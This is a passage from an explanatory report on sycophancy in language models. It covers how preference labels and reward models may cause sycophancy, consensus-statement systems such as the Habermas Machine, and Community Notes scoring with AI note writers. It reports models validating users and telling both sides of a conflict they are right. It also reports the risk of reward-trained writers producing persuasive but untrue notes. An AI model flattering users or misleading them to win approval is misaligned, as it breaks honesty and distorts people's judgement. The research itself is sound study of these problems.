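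The experiments didn't include a neutral reply, partly because people often read neutral replies as mild endorsement. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement making people more stubborn rather than criticism making them more contrite. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right to refuse to apologise, and all the participants lived in the United States. Despite these limits, the study is good evidence that an answer can get higher ratings from the person who reads it while making that person less willing to apologise.

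### Do preference labels cause sycophancy?

Models might learn to flatter from human labels if people rate flattering answers highly, and many researchers have assumed that this happens. OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. The cause of sycophancy matters in practice because a developer who blames the labels will try to fix them.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for the cause in datasets that developers use for preference training. They compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice. The preferred answers more often validated the user's feelings or perspective (38% against 33%) and more often avoided direct guidance (58% against 54%), but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected to train assistants,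 the preferred answers were also more often validating (5% against 4%) and more often indirect (47% against 41%).

The labels reward some sycophantic habits, but only slightly. When 11 models answered requests for advice, 72% of their answers validated the user, compared with 22% of answers written by people. The five-point difference between preferred and rejected answers doesn't obviously explain this 50-point gap.

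The same study tested the models on 1,591 conflicts, each described from both sides. On average, the models told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts. A shopkeeper and a parent who each consulted such a model about the high street could both become more certain of their case. Both might sincerely rate the answer as excellent, and neither label alone would show that the model had also reassured the other side.

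Two studies from late 2026 cast more doubt on the idea that preference labels are the main cause of sycophancy. Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three small open models on three benchmarks, giving nine comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning, every score was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

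On the ELEPHANT questions, for example, the model OLMo 3's sycophancy score rose from 53% after the first stage to 84% after supervised fine-tuning and 88% after preference training. The researchers also looked for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data produced it. Examples from the two later stages produced it about equally strongly on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning as during preference training.

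People's preferences may still account for some of the sycophancy that appears during supervised fine-tuning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the example answers used at that stage were written by other language models that had already been through preference training. All three models in the study also learned from preferences by methods that don't use a separate reward model, so the study doesn't show what happens when a system is strongly optimised for a high reward score.

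Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, start from the point that a model should agree with a user who is right. They sorted users' claims by validity and checked whether people had preferred the more agreeable answer. Their main measure is the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. Besides HH-RLHF, they used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and comparisons by annotators in five countries from Community Alignment.

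| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

People often prefer agreement where it is appropriate, which weakens the claim that they simply like flattery. But in Chatbot Arena, the preference was even stronger when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, which are similar to the claims people make in a local dispute. In the same situation, annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. We can't attribute this difference to the annotators alone, because the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions, but it does show that human labels don't always favour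 agreement.

Optimisation can also turn small gaps in labels into large gaps in outputs. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. Ignoring ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of log(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. Suppose a policy initially writes two answers equally often, and they differ only in how agreeable they are. With the penalty β at 0.1, the best policy would write the more agreeable answer 97% of the time. Even the small gap in Community Alignment would raise its share from 50% to 73%.

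Real answers differ in many other ways, and training rarely reaches this theoretical optimum. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that such extreme amplification is uncommon, at least with the methods they studied. The evidence most likely means that models are often sycophantic before they are trained on any preference labels, and that the labels do little to correct this and sometimes make it worse. If so, a developer who corrects only the labels will still start from a sycophantic model.

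Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour it. They had a language model write a scoring guide for each value and another for its opposite, without mentioning sycophancy, and trained a small model using each guide. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". On average, models trained to favour the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to favour the opposites.

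The difference is modest, and the researchers chose the values in order to find it. Values picked at random produced differences in both directions. The social harmony guide is still a useful warning for anyone with a social objective, because the language model that wrote it turned a reasonable aim into an instruction to avoid disagreement.

### What reward models predict accurately

Labels are noisy as well as incomplete, and the noise limits how well any reward model can predict them. In Stiennon and colleagues' study of summaries, the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. Suppose each judge picks the more popular summary with probability q. Two judges agree if both pick it or neither does, which has probability q² + (1−q)². This equals 0.73 when q is about 0.84. A reward model that always picked the more popular summary would therefore match an individual judge's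 label about 84% of the time, and no scoring rule could do better. If judges are more divided on some pairs than on others, the limit is lower.

Reward models can beat this figure on benchmarks, because benchmark designers favour pairs in which one answer is clearly better. The five strong reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) studied in *Misaligned by Reward* score between 83% and 95% on RewardBench, a standard test covering chat, reasoning and safety.

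For the council, that accuracy helps only as far as the labels track relations between the camps. Suppose the draft that residents prefer is also better for relations in 60% of pairs. A reward model that predicts their preferences 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the outcome, picks the better draft in 58% of pairs (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). If the preferred draft is better in only 40% of pairs, the same model picks the better draft 42% of the time, and predicting preferences more accurately would slightly lower that figure.

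Ghazaryan and Dönmez also tested social judgement directly by turning existing test sets into pairs of texts and checking which text each model scored higher. The first version of their paper covered mostly older and weaker models. The best scores were about 71% for choosing safe answers, 70% for following moral norms and 67% for ethical reasoning, where guessing would give 50%. No model did best on all three, and Beaver 7B preferred the safe answer only 14% of the time.

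A revised version, retitled *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tests the five stronger models and finds better moral judgement. In short stories about everyday situations, these models preferred the action that followed a social norm in 88–95% of cases, even though the prompt did not state the norm. This suggests that the early results partly reflected weak models, and that more capable reward models have learned a good deal of ordinary moral knowledge.

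The reward models did less well on stereotypes. The researchers gave each model the start of a short text and two sensible continuations, one that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. A model called Skywork-8B preferred the stereotype in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% about occupations, but only 43% about race and 40% about religion (percentages converted from the paper's log-odds). These opposite biases cancelled out in the average, which was about 51%. In a wider group of 16 reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, and none significantly preferred the reverse.

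A high benchmark score gives little assurance that a reward model is free of gender bias. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on the tests of safety, morality and ethics, but only −0.09 with the size of gender bias on a separate test. Two tests of gender bias can also give conflicting results. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between male and female versions of a sentence, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models.

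A model can also avoid stereotypes by favouring irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, although this preference disappeared when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation. A council that rewarded drafts for avoiding offence could similarly give a high score to a statement that has little to do with the high street.

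Reward models trained in similar ways can also score the same text differently. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) showed this by testing ten leading open models, adding every word or word fragment in their vocabularies, one at a time, to a prompt about values. The council's choice of reward model could therefore affect which draft wins. Neither that study nor Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests show how the winning text affects its readers.

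### Asking a better question

Part of the trouble may be that engagement ranking learns from behaviour, and people often linger on things they wish they hadn't seen. Asking them what they want seems better. Milli and colleagues tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet.

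Tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about their opponents (by 0.17). Users valued the algorithm's choices very slightly more overall, but valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

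The researchers next simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed. The two feeds didn't differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

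Asking people what they want lets them reflect, but they still answer according to their own preferences. A parent who thinks carefully about which drafts to read may still choose the ones that criticise shopkeepers. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced bias towards people's own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case more reflection won't remove it.

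A small change to how the feed broke ties helped more. Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see similar tweets, so many tweets tied. The first version of the feed broke ties at random. When the researchers instead favoured tweets that were less hostile towards political opponents, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The feed did just as well by users' own ratings, because the change affected only the choice between tweets they had rated equally.

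The council could similarly ask residents which drafts they like, then ask the other camp whether those drafts treat it fairly. That would include some of the people the drafts affect, although they would still be judging the text before the meeting. Milli and colleagues' simulation also drew on a limited set of tweets. About half of each user's tweets came from the engagement algorithm, so the set may have included few civil tweets from opponents. If people could choose from all of a platform's posts, they might choose more civil posts from opponents, or they might find it easier to avoid opponents altogether.

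## Predicting and combining a group's approval

Even if the council asks good questions and corrects for who answered them, it must still decide what to do when shopkeepers and parents disagree. An ordinary reward model follows the majority of labels. Instead, researchers who build systems for writing consensus statements predict each person's view separately and combine the predictions by an explicit rule. Their experiments directly test the third assumption, that one number can rank drafts correctly for a whole group.

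### One prediction per person

Most later work starts from the five-step system in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022).

1. Four or five people each write a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits.
2. A language model reads the question and the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
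3. A reward model reads the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how much that person would agree with the candidate. With five people and 16 candidates, it makes 80 predictions.
4. A social welfare function, which is a rule for turning several people's scores into one score for the group, gives each candidate a total.
5. The group sees the candidate with the highest total, and each member rates their agreement with it from 1 to 7.

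To train the reward model, the researchers converted each participant's ratings into pairs of statements, one preferred to the other. They dropped pairs whose ratings differed by a point or less, which left 10,434. The model's only information about a person is the paragraph they wrote, so it can make predictions for a resident who has never labelled anything. If that resident writes only two vague sentences, though, the model has little information to use.

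### Choosing a rule

Bakker and colleagues took their rules from a family used in welfare economics, in which a number α sets how strongly the rule penalises inequality. For people with scores u₁ to uₙ, the group's welfare is:

W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, this is the ordinary mean, or utilitarian welfare. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the value it approaches as α nears 1, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. This is called Nash welfare. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score in the group. Economists call this rule egalitarian or Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by how its worst-off members fare.

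Suppose the group is two parents and a shopkeeper. For draft A, the reward model predicts agreement scores of 7 and 6 for the parents and 2 for the shopkeeper. For draft B, it predicts 5, 5 and 4.

| Rule | A | B | Choice | A if the model predicts 4.5 for the shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 0) | 5.00 | 4.67 | A | 5.83 |
| Root of the product (α = 1) | 4.38 | 4.64 | B | 5.74 |
| Minimum (α → ∞) | 2 | 4 | B | 4.5 |
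| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | A | 3 votes |

A wins on the mean score because the parents' enthusiasm outweighs the shopkeeper's objection. A also wins a majority vote, but a vote doesn't take into account how strongly anyone feels. Under the formula, the choice switches from A to B when α passes about 0.6. The council can't work out the right α from the scores, because it depends on how much the shopkeeper should have to put up with for the parents' benefit.

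The last column shows the results if the model overestimates the shopkeeper's view of A by 2.5 points. Every rule then chooses A, even the minimum rule, which the council might have adopted to protect the shopkeeper. The minimum rule switches to A once the error exceeds 2 points, and the product rule switches after an error of 0.4. Rules that give a dissenter more influence also depend more on accurate predictions of that dissenter's views.

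Prediction errors are unlikely to affect everyone equally. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) compare an inaccurate prediction to a confusing ballot paper, and warn that a reward model may misread people from under-represented groups and people who struggle to put their views into words. Average accuracy can hide this, since a model that is right 85% of the time for four-fifths of residents and 60% of the time for the rest is right 80% of the time overall. Bakker and colleagues also trained their reward model only on data from participants who gave similar ratings when they saw the same statement twice, which excluded about a third of participants. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 candidates slightly increases the problem, because the model is more likely to have overrated the winner than the others.

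Another problem is that one person's scores may not be comparable with another's. The reward model learned only from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so adding 4 to both of the shopkeeper's scores would fit its training data equally well. This would raise the means of A and B by the same amount, so A would still have the higher mean. But the lowest score would become 6 for A and 5 for B, so the minimum rule would select A instead of B. Because one network scores everyone, the scores may be roughly comparable in practice, but this kind of training doesn't ensure it. Bakker and colleagues state that they assume comparability for simplicity.

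### What participants thought of the statements

Before writing their opinions, participants rated a one-sided starting position, for example that the country should lower its speed limits. Groups were divided over the starting position in about half the rounds. In those rounds, 65.6% of the statements chosen by the mean rule divided the group less than the starting position had. The system had two attempts per question, and in 40.8% of the rounds it produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

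The system would have achieved much of this without a reward model. Statements from the same language model, with no selection among them, won unanimous support in 31.9% of divided rounds. Statements from the original model, given only a written instruction, won it in 33.8%. Selection added seven to nine percentage points. Training the language model on highly rated statements raised people's average agreement more than selection did, but did not increase unanimous support.

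The researchers also tested whether the system was using the opinions or just writing statements that anyone would like, by sometimes leaving out one or two of the five opinions without telling the group. People whose opinions were missing agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated its quality about the same as everyone else did. This is good evidence that the statements reflected the opinions supplied and that people notice when a statement leaves out their opinions.

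Changing the welfare function made no measurable difference. In a separate experiment, the researchers selected statements by the mean, the product and the minimum, then scored people's actual ratings by each rule. No rule selected the statements that scored best by that rule. The only difference clearly beyond chance was that statements chosen by the mean had a higher minimum rating than those chosen by the minimum.

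Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the mean already raises the lowest rating, so the rules often favour similar statements. The candidates may also have been too alike for the rule to make much difference, since it can only select from what the language model wrote. The minimum rule would also do badly if predictions for dissenters were noisy or not comparable with those for other people. The result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of rule is unimportant. The study used small groups of online participants, and the researchers had removed the questions most likely to provoke extreme views. The rule would probably matter more for a town choosing between drafts as different as A and B.

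### The Habermas Machine

The same research group at Google DeepMind changed the design in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). They named the system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would agree. The system still writes 16 candidates and predicts each person's response, but uses the predictions only to rank the candidates for each person. It then holds a simulated election with those rankings.

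The election uses the Schulze method, which counts how many people rank each statement above each of the others. A statement that beats all the others wins. When the majorities form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories from one statement to another. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. The winner is the statement whose strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Adding near-copies of a statement doesn't split its vote, which is useful when a language model writes many similar drafts.

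Rankings avoid the problem of comparing one person's score with another's. Tessler and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that rankings also give people less to gain from exaggerating how strongly they feel. But rankings discard real information about strength of feeling. In the three-person example, the Schulze method chooses A by two votes to one, whether the shopkeeper mildly prefers B or finds A insulting.

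The Habermas Machine also added a round of criticism. It runs its simulated election several times and shows the winning statements to the group, whose members rank them. Each member then writes a private critique of the top-ranked statement. The machine uses these critiques to write revised statements, which the group also ranks. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and participants never talk to one another.

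### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups of six, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This comparison had no critique round, and the mediators had some training but were not professionals. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, which raised their ratings, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

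People preferred revised statements to the originals in 64–68% of cases. They might have favoured the later version because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the critiques. Participants ranked those revisions below the ones that used the critiques.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) removed one component at a time and found that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement. This strengthens the case for predicting each person's view, because Bakker and colleagues had found only a modest benefit from selection. In 2024, the fine-tuned system also outperformed a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer general-purpose model.

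Groups also became less divided on the questions themselves. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. Across three sets of participants, agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change, so the effect didn't come just from learning what others thought.

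In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won. They suggest that private mediation may bring people together whether a person or a machine writes the statement. If so, the machine's advantage is mainly speed and cost, since it writes in seconds what took people several minutes.

To find out whose views the statements reflected, the researchers converted opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning and placed them on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques had evidently helped them. On balance, people's own positions moved towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

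The final test was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. After three weekly sessions, opinion had shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Groups did not move significantly further when the machine's statements leaned towards one side, but the estimated effect was in the direction that bias would produce (p = 0.15), so a small influence remains possible.

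### Guaranteeing minorities a say

An average weight of 0.36 doesn't protect any particular minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Schulze method readily overrides a minority to satisfy a slight majority. In its example, a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. The method ignores near-copies, which is normally an advantage, but here it means that the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one.

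They propose a veto instead, which lets a group of voters block a statement if there are enough alternatives that every member prefers. The smaller the group, the more alternatives it needs. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer alternatives that make up more than 70% of what the language model would write. In the insult example, the alternatives make up 99%, so any group larger than 1% could block it. Economists call the set of statements that no group can block the proportional veto core.

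With the veto, the result depends heavily on what the language model writes. Suppose every draft resembles either A or B from the three-person example. The shopkeeper, who is a third of the group, can block A only if more than two-thirds of the drafts resemble B. The two parents can block B if more than a third resemble A. B therefore survives if 80% of the drafts resemble it, but A survives if the drafts are evenly split. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other options, drawing voters at random and having the model write from each one's perspective.

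They tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT generated for 100 fictional people on each of six topics. Using only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, their method found statements that few or no groups could come close to blocking, while the Schulze method sometimes chose easily blocked ones. A language model asked to write a common-ground statement also did well, unless it was poorly matched to the population. The guarantee is mathematical, and it is still unknown whether real minorities would feel better represented.

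Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, account for fairness while the statement is being written. If people vote only on finished statements, they can choose only among the compromises the language model generated. Blair and Larson's system represents each person by a language model given that person's opinion, and treats the probability this model assigns to a text as the person's approval of it. The system writes a statement one word or word fragment at a time and can use these probabilities at every step.

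One version follows the egalitarian rule and searches for the statement that gets the highest approval from whoever likes it least. The other produces a lottery over statements, chosen to maximise the product of people's expected approval. In the three-person example, the best lottery would choose A about 21% of the time and B the rest. Blair and Larson prove that no group could use its proportional share of the probability to make some members better off and none worse off. This is a strong form of fairness, but it applies before the draw, and the shopkeeper would still fare badly if the council opened its only meeting with A.

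In their tests, the egalitarian search did better for the least satisfied person than either best-of-n or the Habermas Machine. But they measured satisfaction by how predictable the statement was to the model representing that person, rather than by asking people. A sentence can be predictable because it expresses someone's view, or because it is a common thing to say. Their formula also adds up log probabilities, so each extra word lowers everyone's score, which favours short statements unless there is a correction for length.

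### Does endorsing a statement improve relations?

In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra criticises the Habermas Machine study for not measuring whether participants came to respect, trust or understand one another. Sætra also thinks the friction the machine removes is often useful, because people learn what others value by arguing with them.

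In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues agree that private mediation largely lacks the trust and empathy that can develop face to face. They call it an open question whether people need them to write a good proposal and carry it out. The answer may depend on the purpose, since trust matters more in resolving a conflict than in agreeing on the text of a document. They also report that participants often said they had learned about other views and almost never felt unwanted pressure to change their own. This is encouraging, but the council's purpose is close to conflict resolution, where by this account trust matters more. The council could easily test the effect by adding a feeling thermometer before and after the exercise.

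Participants may also have trusted the statements for the wrong reason. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a May 2025 letter to *Science* that people may see the machine as objective because they misunderstand the choices behind it, such as how it ranks statements and how developers tuned it. In the three-person example, the shopkeeper might accept A as the neutral result of a calculation, unaware that another reasonable rule would have chosen B.

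Tessler and colleagues worry more about the opposite reaction, in which people reject a fair result because an algorithm produced it. They suggest explaining how the system works, showing people what it predicted about them and letting them correct those predictions, which would help with both problems. Researchers could measure either bias by showing different people the same statement and telling some that a person wrote it and others that a machine did. The supposed author made no significant difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments with personal advice, but it might for a statement made on behalf of a whole group.

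A deeper objection is that agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises Volpe's 2025 argument that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to speak for themselves. On this view, a system that rewards endorsement would count a useful disagreement as a failure.

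Tessler and colleagues reply that "common ground" needn't mean a shared opinion. A statement can describe where a group agrees and where it disagrees, and people may endorse it because it describes the dispute fairly. The council could find it very useful to have a statement that everyone wants children to be safe, but residents disagree about whether shops could survive without deliveries. However, the reward model was trained on ratings of how much people agreed with a statement, and these ratings don't distinguish a fair description of a dispute from a vague sentence that avoids it. The reply shows that the system can produce such descriptions, but not that the reward model scores them more highly.

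Zaghouani proposes rewarding other qualities as well as endorsement. A statement would gain points for covering each cluster of opinion and for representing minority clusters, and lose points for omitting important criticisms. Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresented them. The design would penalise a draft that ignored deliveries, provided someone had mentioned them. Zaghouani hasn't tested it, and someone would have to decide how much each quality counts, which raises the same question as choosing α.

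### From five people to a town

Tessler and colleagues tested groups of at most five people, and they warn that larger groups might get short, bland statements. If each member independently had a 2% chance of objecting to a specific proposal, a group of five would accept it unanimously about 90% of the time, but a group of 200 would do so only about 2% of the time. A system that sought unanimity in the larger group would have to drop almost everything specific. The minimum rule has the same weakness, because a large group nearly always includes someone who strongly dislikes any definite claim.

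As a remedy, they suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level, which would make the process easier to check than a single summary of a thousand opinions.

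Layers can also distort the result if a majority decides at each level. A position could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 residents out of 1,000. Assigning people to tables at random would make this extreme case very unlikely. But it would also leave a minority of 20% outnumbered at nearly every table, so the minority's concerns would reach the next level only if the tables' statements included them.

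## Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

In most of the consensus systems above, a larger camp has more influence on the result. Bridging systems instead reward approval from people who usually disagree, so a large camp can't win by numbers alone. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its score passes a threshold.

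### How the score works

Twitter, as X was then called, started the programme in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described its algorithm in *Birdwatch* (2022). The algorithm codes the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and models each rating as a sum:

rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + f_rater × f_note

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater intercept, i_rater, is higher for people who rate generously. The rater factor, f_rater, places a person on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor, f_note, shows which end of that scale the note appeals to. The note intercept, i_note, measures the approval that the other terms don't explain, and is the note's score.

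The algorithm fits all these numbers together so that predicted ratings match real ones, without any data on who belongs to which camp. People who like the same notes end up with similar factors. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that on X, negative factors closely match left-leaning raters and positive factors match right-leaning ones.

Suppose the council uses the same model for its drafts. The overall mean is 0.4, every resident's intercept is 0, and the factor is −1 for shopkeepers and +1 for parents. One draft takes the shopkeepers' side, so they rate it 1 and parents rate it 0. The model then requires:

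1 = 0.4 + i_note − f_note

0 = 0.4 + i_note + f_note

Adding the two lines gives 1 = 0.8 + 2 × i_note, so the draft's intercept is 0.1. Its factor is −0.5, which marks it as a shopkeepers' draft. Both camps rate another draft 0.8, so its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.4.

If 80% of the raters are shopkeepers, both drafts average 0.8, so a system that ranked drafts by their average rating would rank them equally. The intercepts remain 0.1 and 0.4 whatever the mix of raters, because the equations depend on how each camp rates a draft, not on the camp's size.

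Real ratings never fit this neatly, so the algorithm can explain them in more than one way. It penalises large intercepts more heavily than large factors. *Community Notes by X* explains that this makes the model attribute as much of the ratings as possible to viewpoint, so only the remaining approval raises a note's score.

A draft can have a high intercept even if one camp likes it more than the other. In the example, the intercept is the average of the two camps' ratings minus the overall mean, so a draft that shopkeepers rate 1 and parents rate 0.6 also scores 0.4. Community Notes therefore has an extra filter for lopsided support. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, this filter holds back a note whose early ratings are sharply polarised, even if most are positive.

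The algorithm also uses whichever scale of viewpoints best explains the ratings. If residents' ratings of drafts split mainly by national party, the algorithm would reward drafts that please supporters of both parties, though shopkeepers and parents might still disagree about them.

### Training a writer on the score

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), including members of the Community Notes team, proposed using this score to train language models. Their method, which they called reinforcement learning from community feedback, has four steps.

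1. A language model writes a note about a post.
2. A reward model predicts how various kinds of people would rate the note.
3. The system works out the intercept that those ratings would produce.
4. Training uses this expected intercept as the reward.

In the town, if the reward model predicted ratings of 0.9 from shopkeepers and 0.5 from parents, the reward would be 0.3. Like the Habermas Machine, this design predicts separate reactions before combining them, so developers can check each group's predicted ratings against real ones. But if the model overestimates the parents' rating by 0.2, the reward rises by 0.1, just as it would if parents actually rated the draft 0.2 higher.

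One of several risks Li and colleagues foresee is that models could learn to write persuasive but untrue notes. If ratings don't match accuracy perfectly, a polished but misleading note may score better than a correct one. Better models could make this worse, because they could assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim and raters would struggle to spot the errors.

Another risk is uniform, inoffensive prose. Suppose a draft says how many shops would lose their deliveries. Shopkeepers rate it 1, parents rate it 0.1, and its intercept is 0.15. A second draft says everyone wants a safe and lively high street. Both groups rate it 0.6, and its intercept is 0.2. Training on the intercept would favour the second draft, although it gives the meeting no information. Li and colleagues expect a system that only maximised the predicted score to settle quickly on something safe and bland. They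 suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research, but they don't say how much weight novelty should get.

They also worry that language models could write more notes than volunteers can rate, and that human writers might lose interest. Both would weaken the supply of human judgement the method depends on.

### Has anyone trained a model this way?

X has trained a model on Community Notes data, but it hasn't disclosed whether the reward was an expected intercept. The company opened the programme to AI writers in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these writers, which X's own team runs. This writer uses two language models, an ordinary version of X's Grok with detailed instructions and CN Grok, which had extra training to research and write notes,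 using "inputs about what people previously found helpful".

That description fits both the proposal by Li and colleagues and simpler methods, such as training the model to imitate notes that earned a high score. Other reports are no more specific. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, says the programme's leaders called the ratings very useful for training Grok to write about the environment in terms that both climate campaigners and religious believers would recognise. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes one of those leaders, Keith Coleman, on "continuous learning from community feedback" in a feature that lets people suggest changes to an AI's draft.

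X's system selects notes by predicted approval. Each language model writes up to three candidates, and a small classifier picks the best. The classifier learned from past ratings to predict whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Further models then reject notes that seem unlikely to earn public display. In four weeks of June 2026, the system produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 earned public display. The system also monitors incoming ratings and can delete a note after as few as three.

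Miller and colleagues compare the whole system with other writers, so their results don't show what CN Grok's training contributed. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, found that about 9% of notes from X's AI accounts were displayed, counting deleted notes. That rate was similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some prolific human writers. This is little evidence that training on community data produces better notes, although the writers also choose different posts.

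The fear of overloading raters has so far proved only partly right. In September 2026, X's six accounts wrote 55% of all displayed notes. DiResta reports that 88% of notes lack enough ratings for a decision, but this share has been fairly stable for three years. In June, X's system wrote 41% of proposed notes and used only 22% of ratings, partly because it deleted its weaker notes early. Total daily output of displayed notes has risen by 86% since AI writers joined.

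X also limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, and raises the limit with the writer's success rate, from 50 notes a day at 10% to 500 at 20%. This saves raters' time, but it also encourages writers that choose their own subjects to avoid the disputes for which bridging is most useful, because agreement on them is harder to reach. R Street Institute found that between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 22.2% of AI notes about celebrities and entertainment but only 15.8% of those about politics.

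A few operators also now decide much of what gets corrected. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* observes that the bots' languages and topics reflect how their makers set them up. Having so few operators makes uniform prose more likely too. The notes are public, so researchers could measure whether they have become more alike since 2025.

### A field test of AI-written notes

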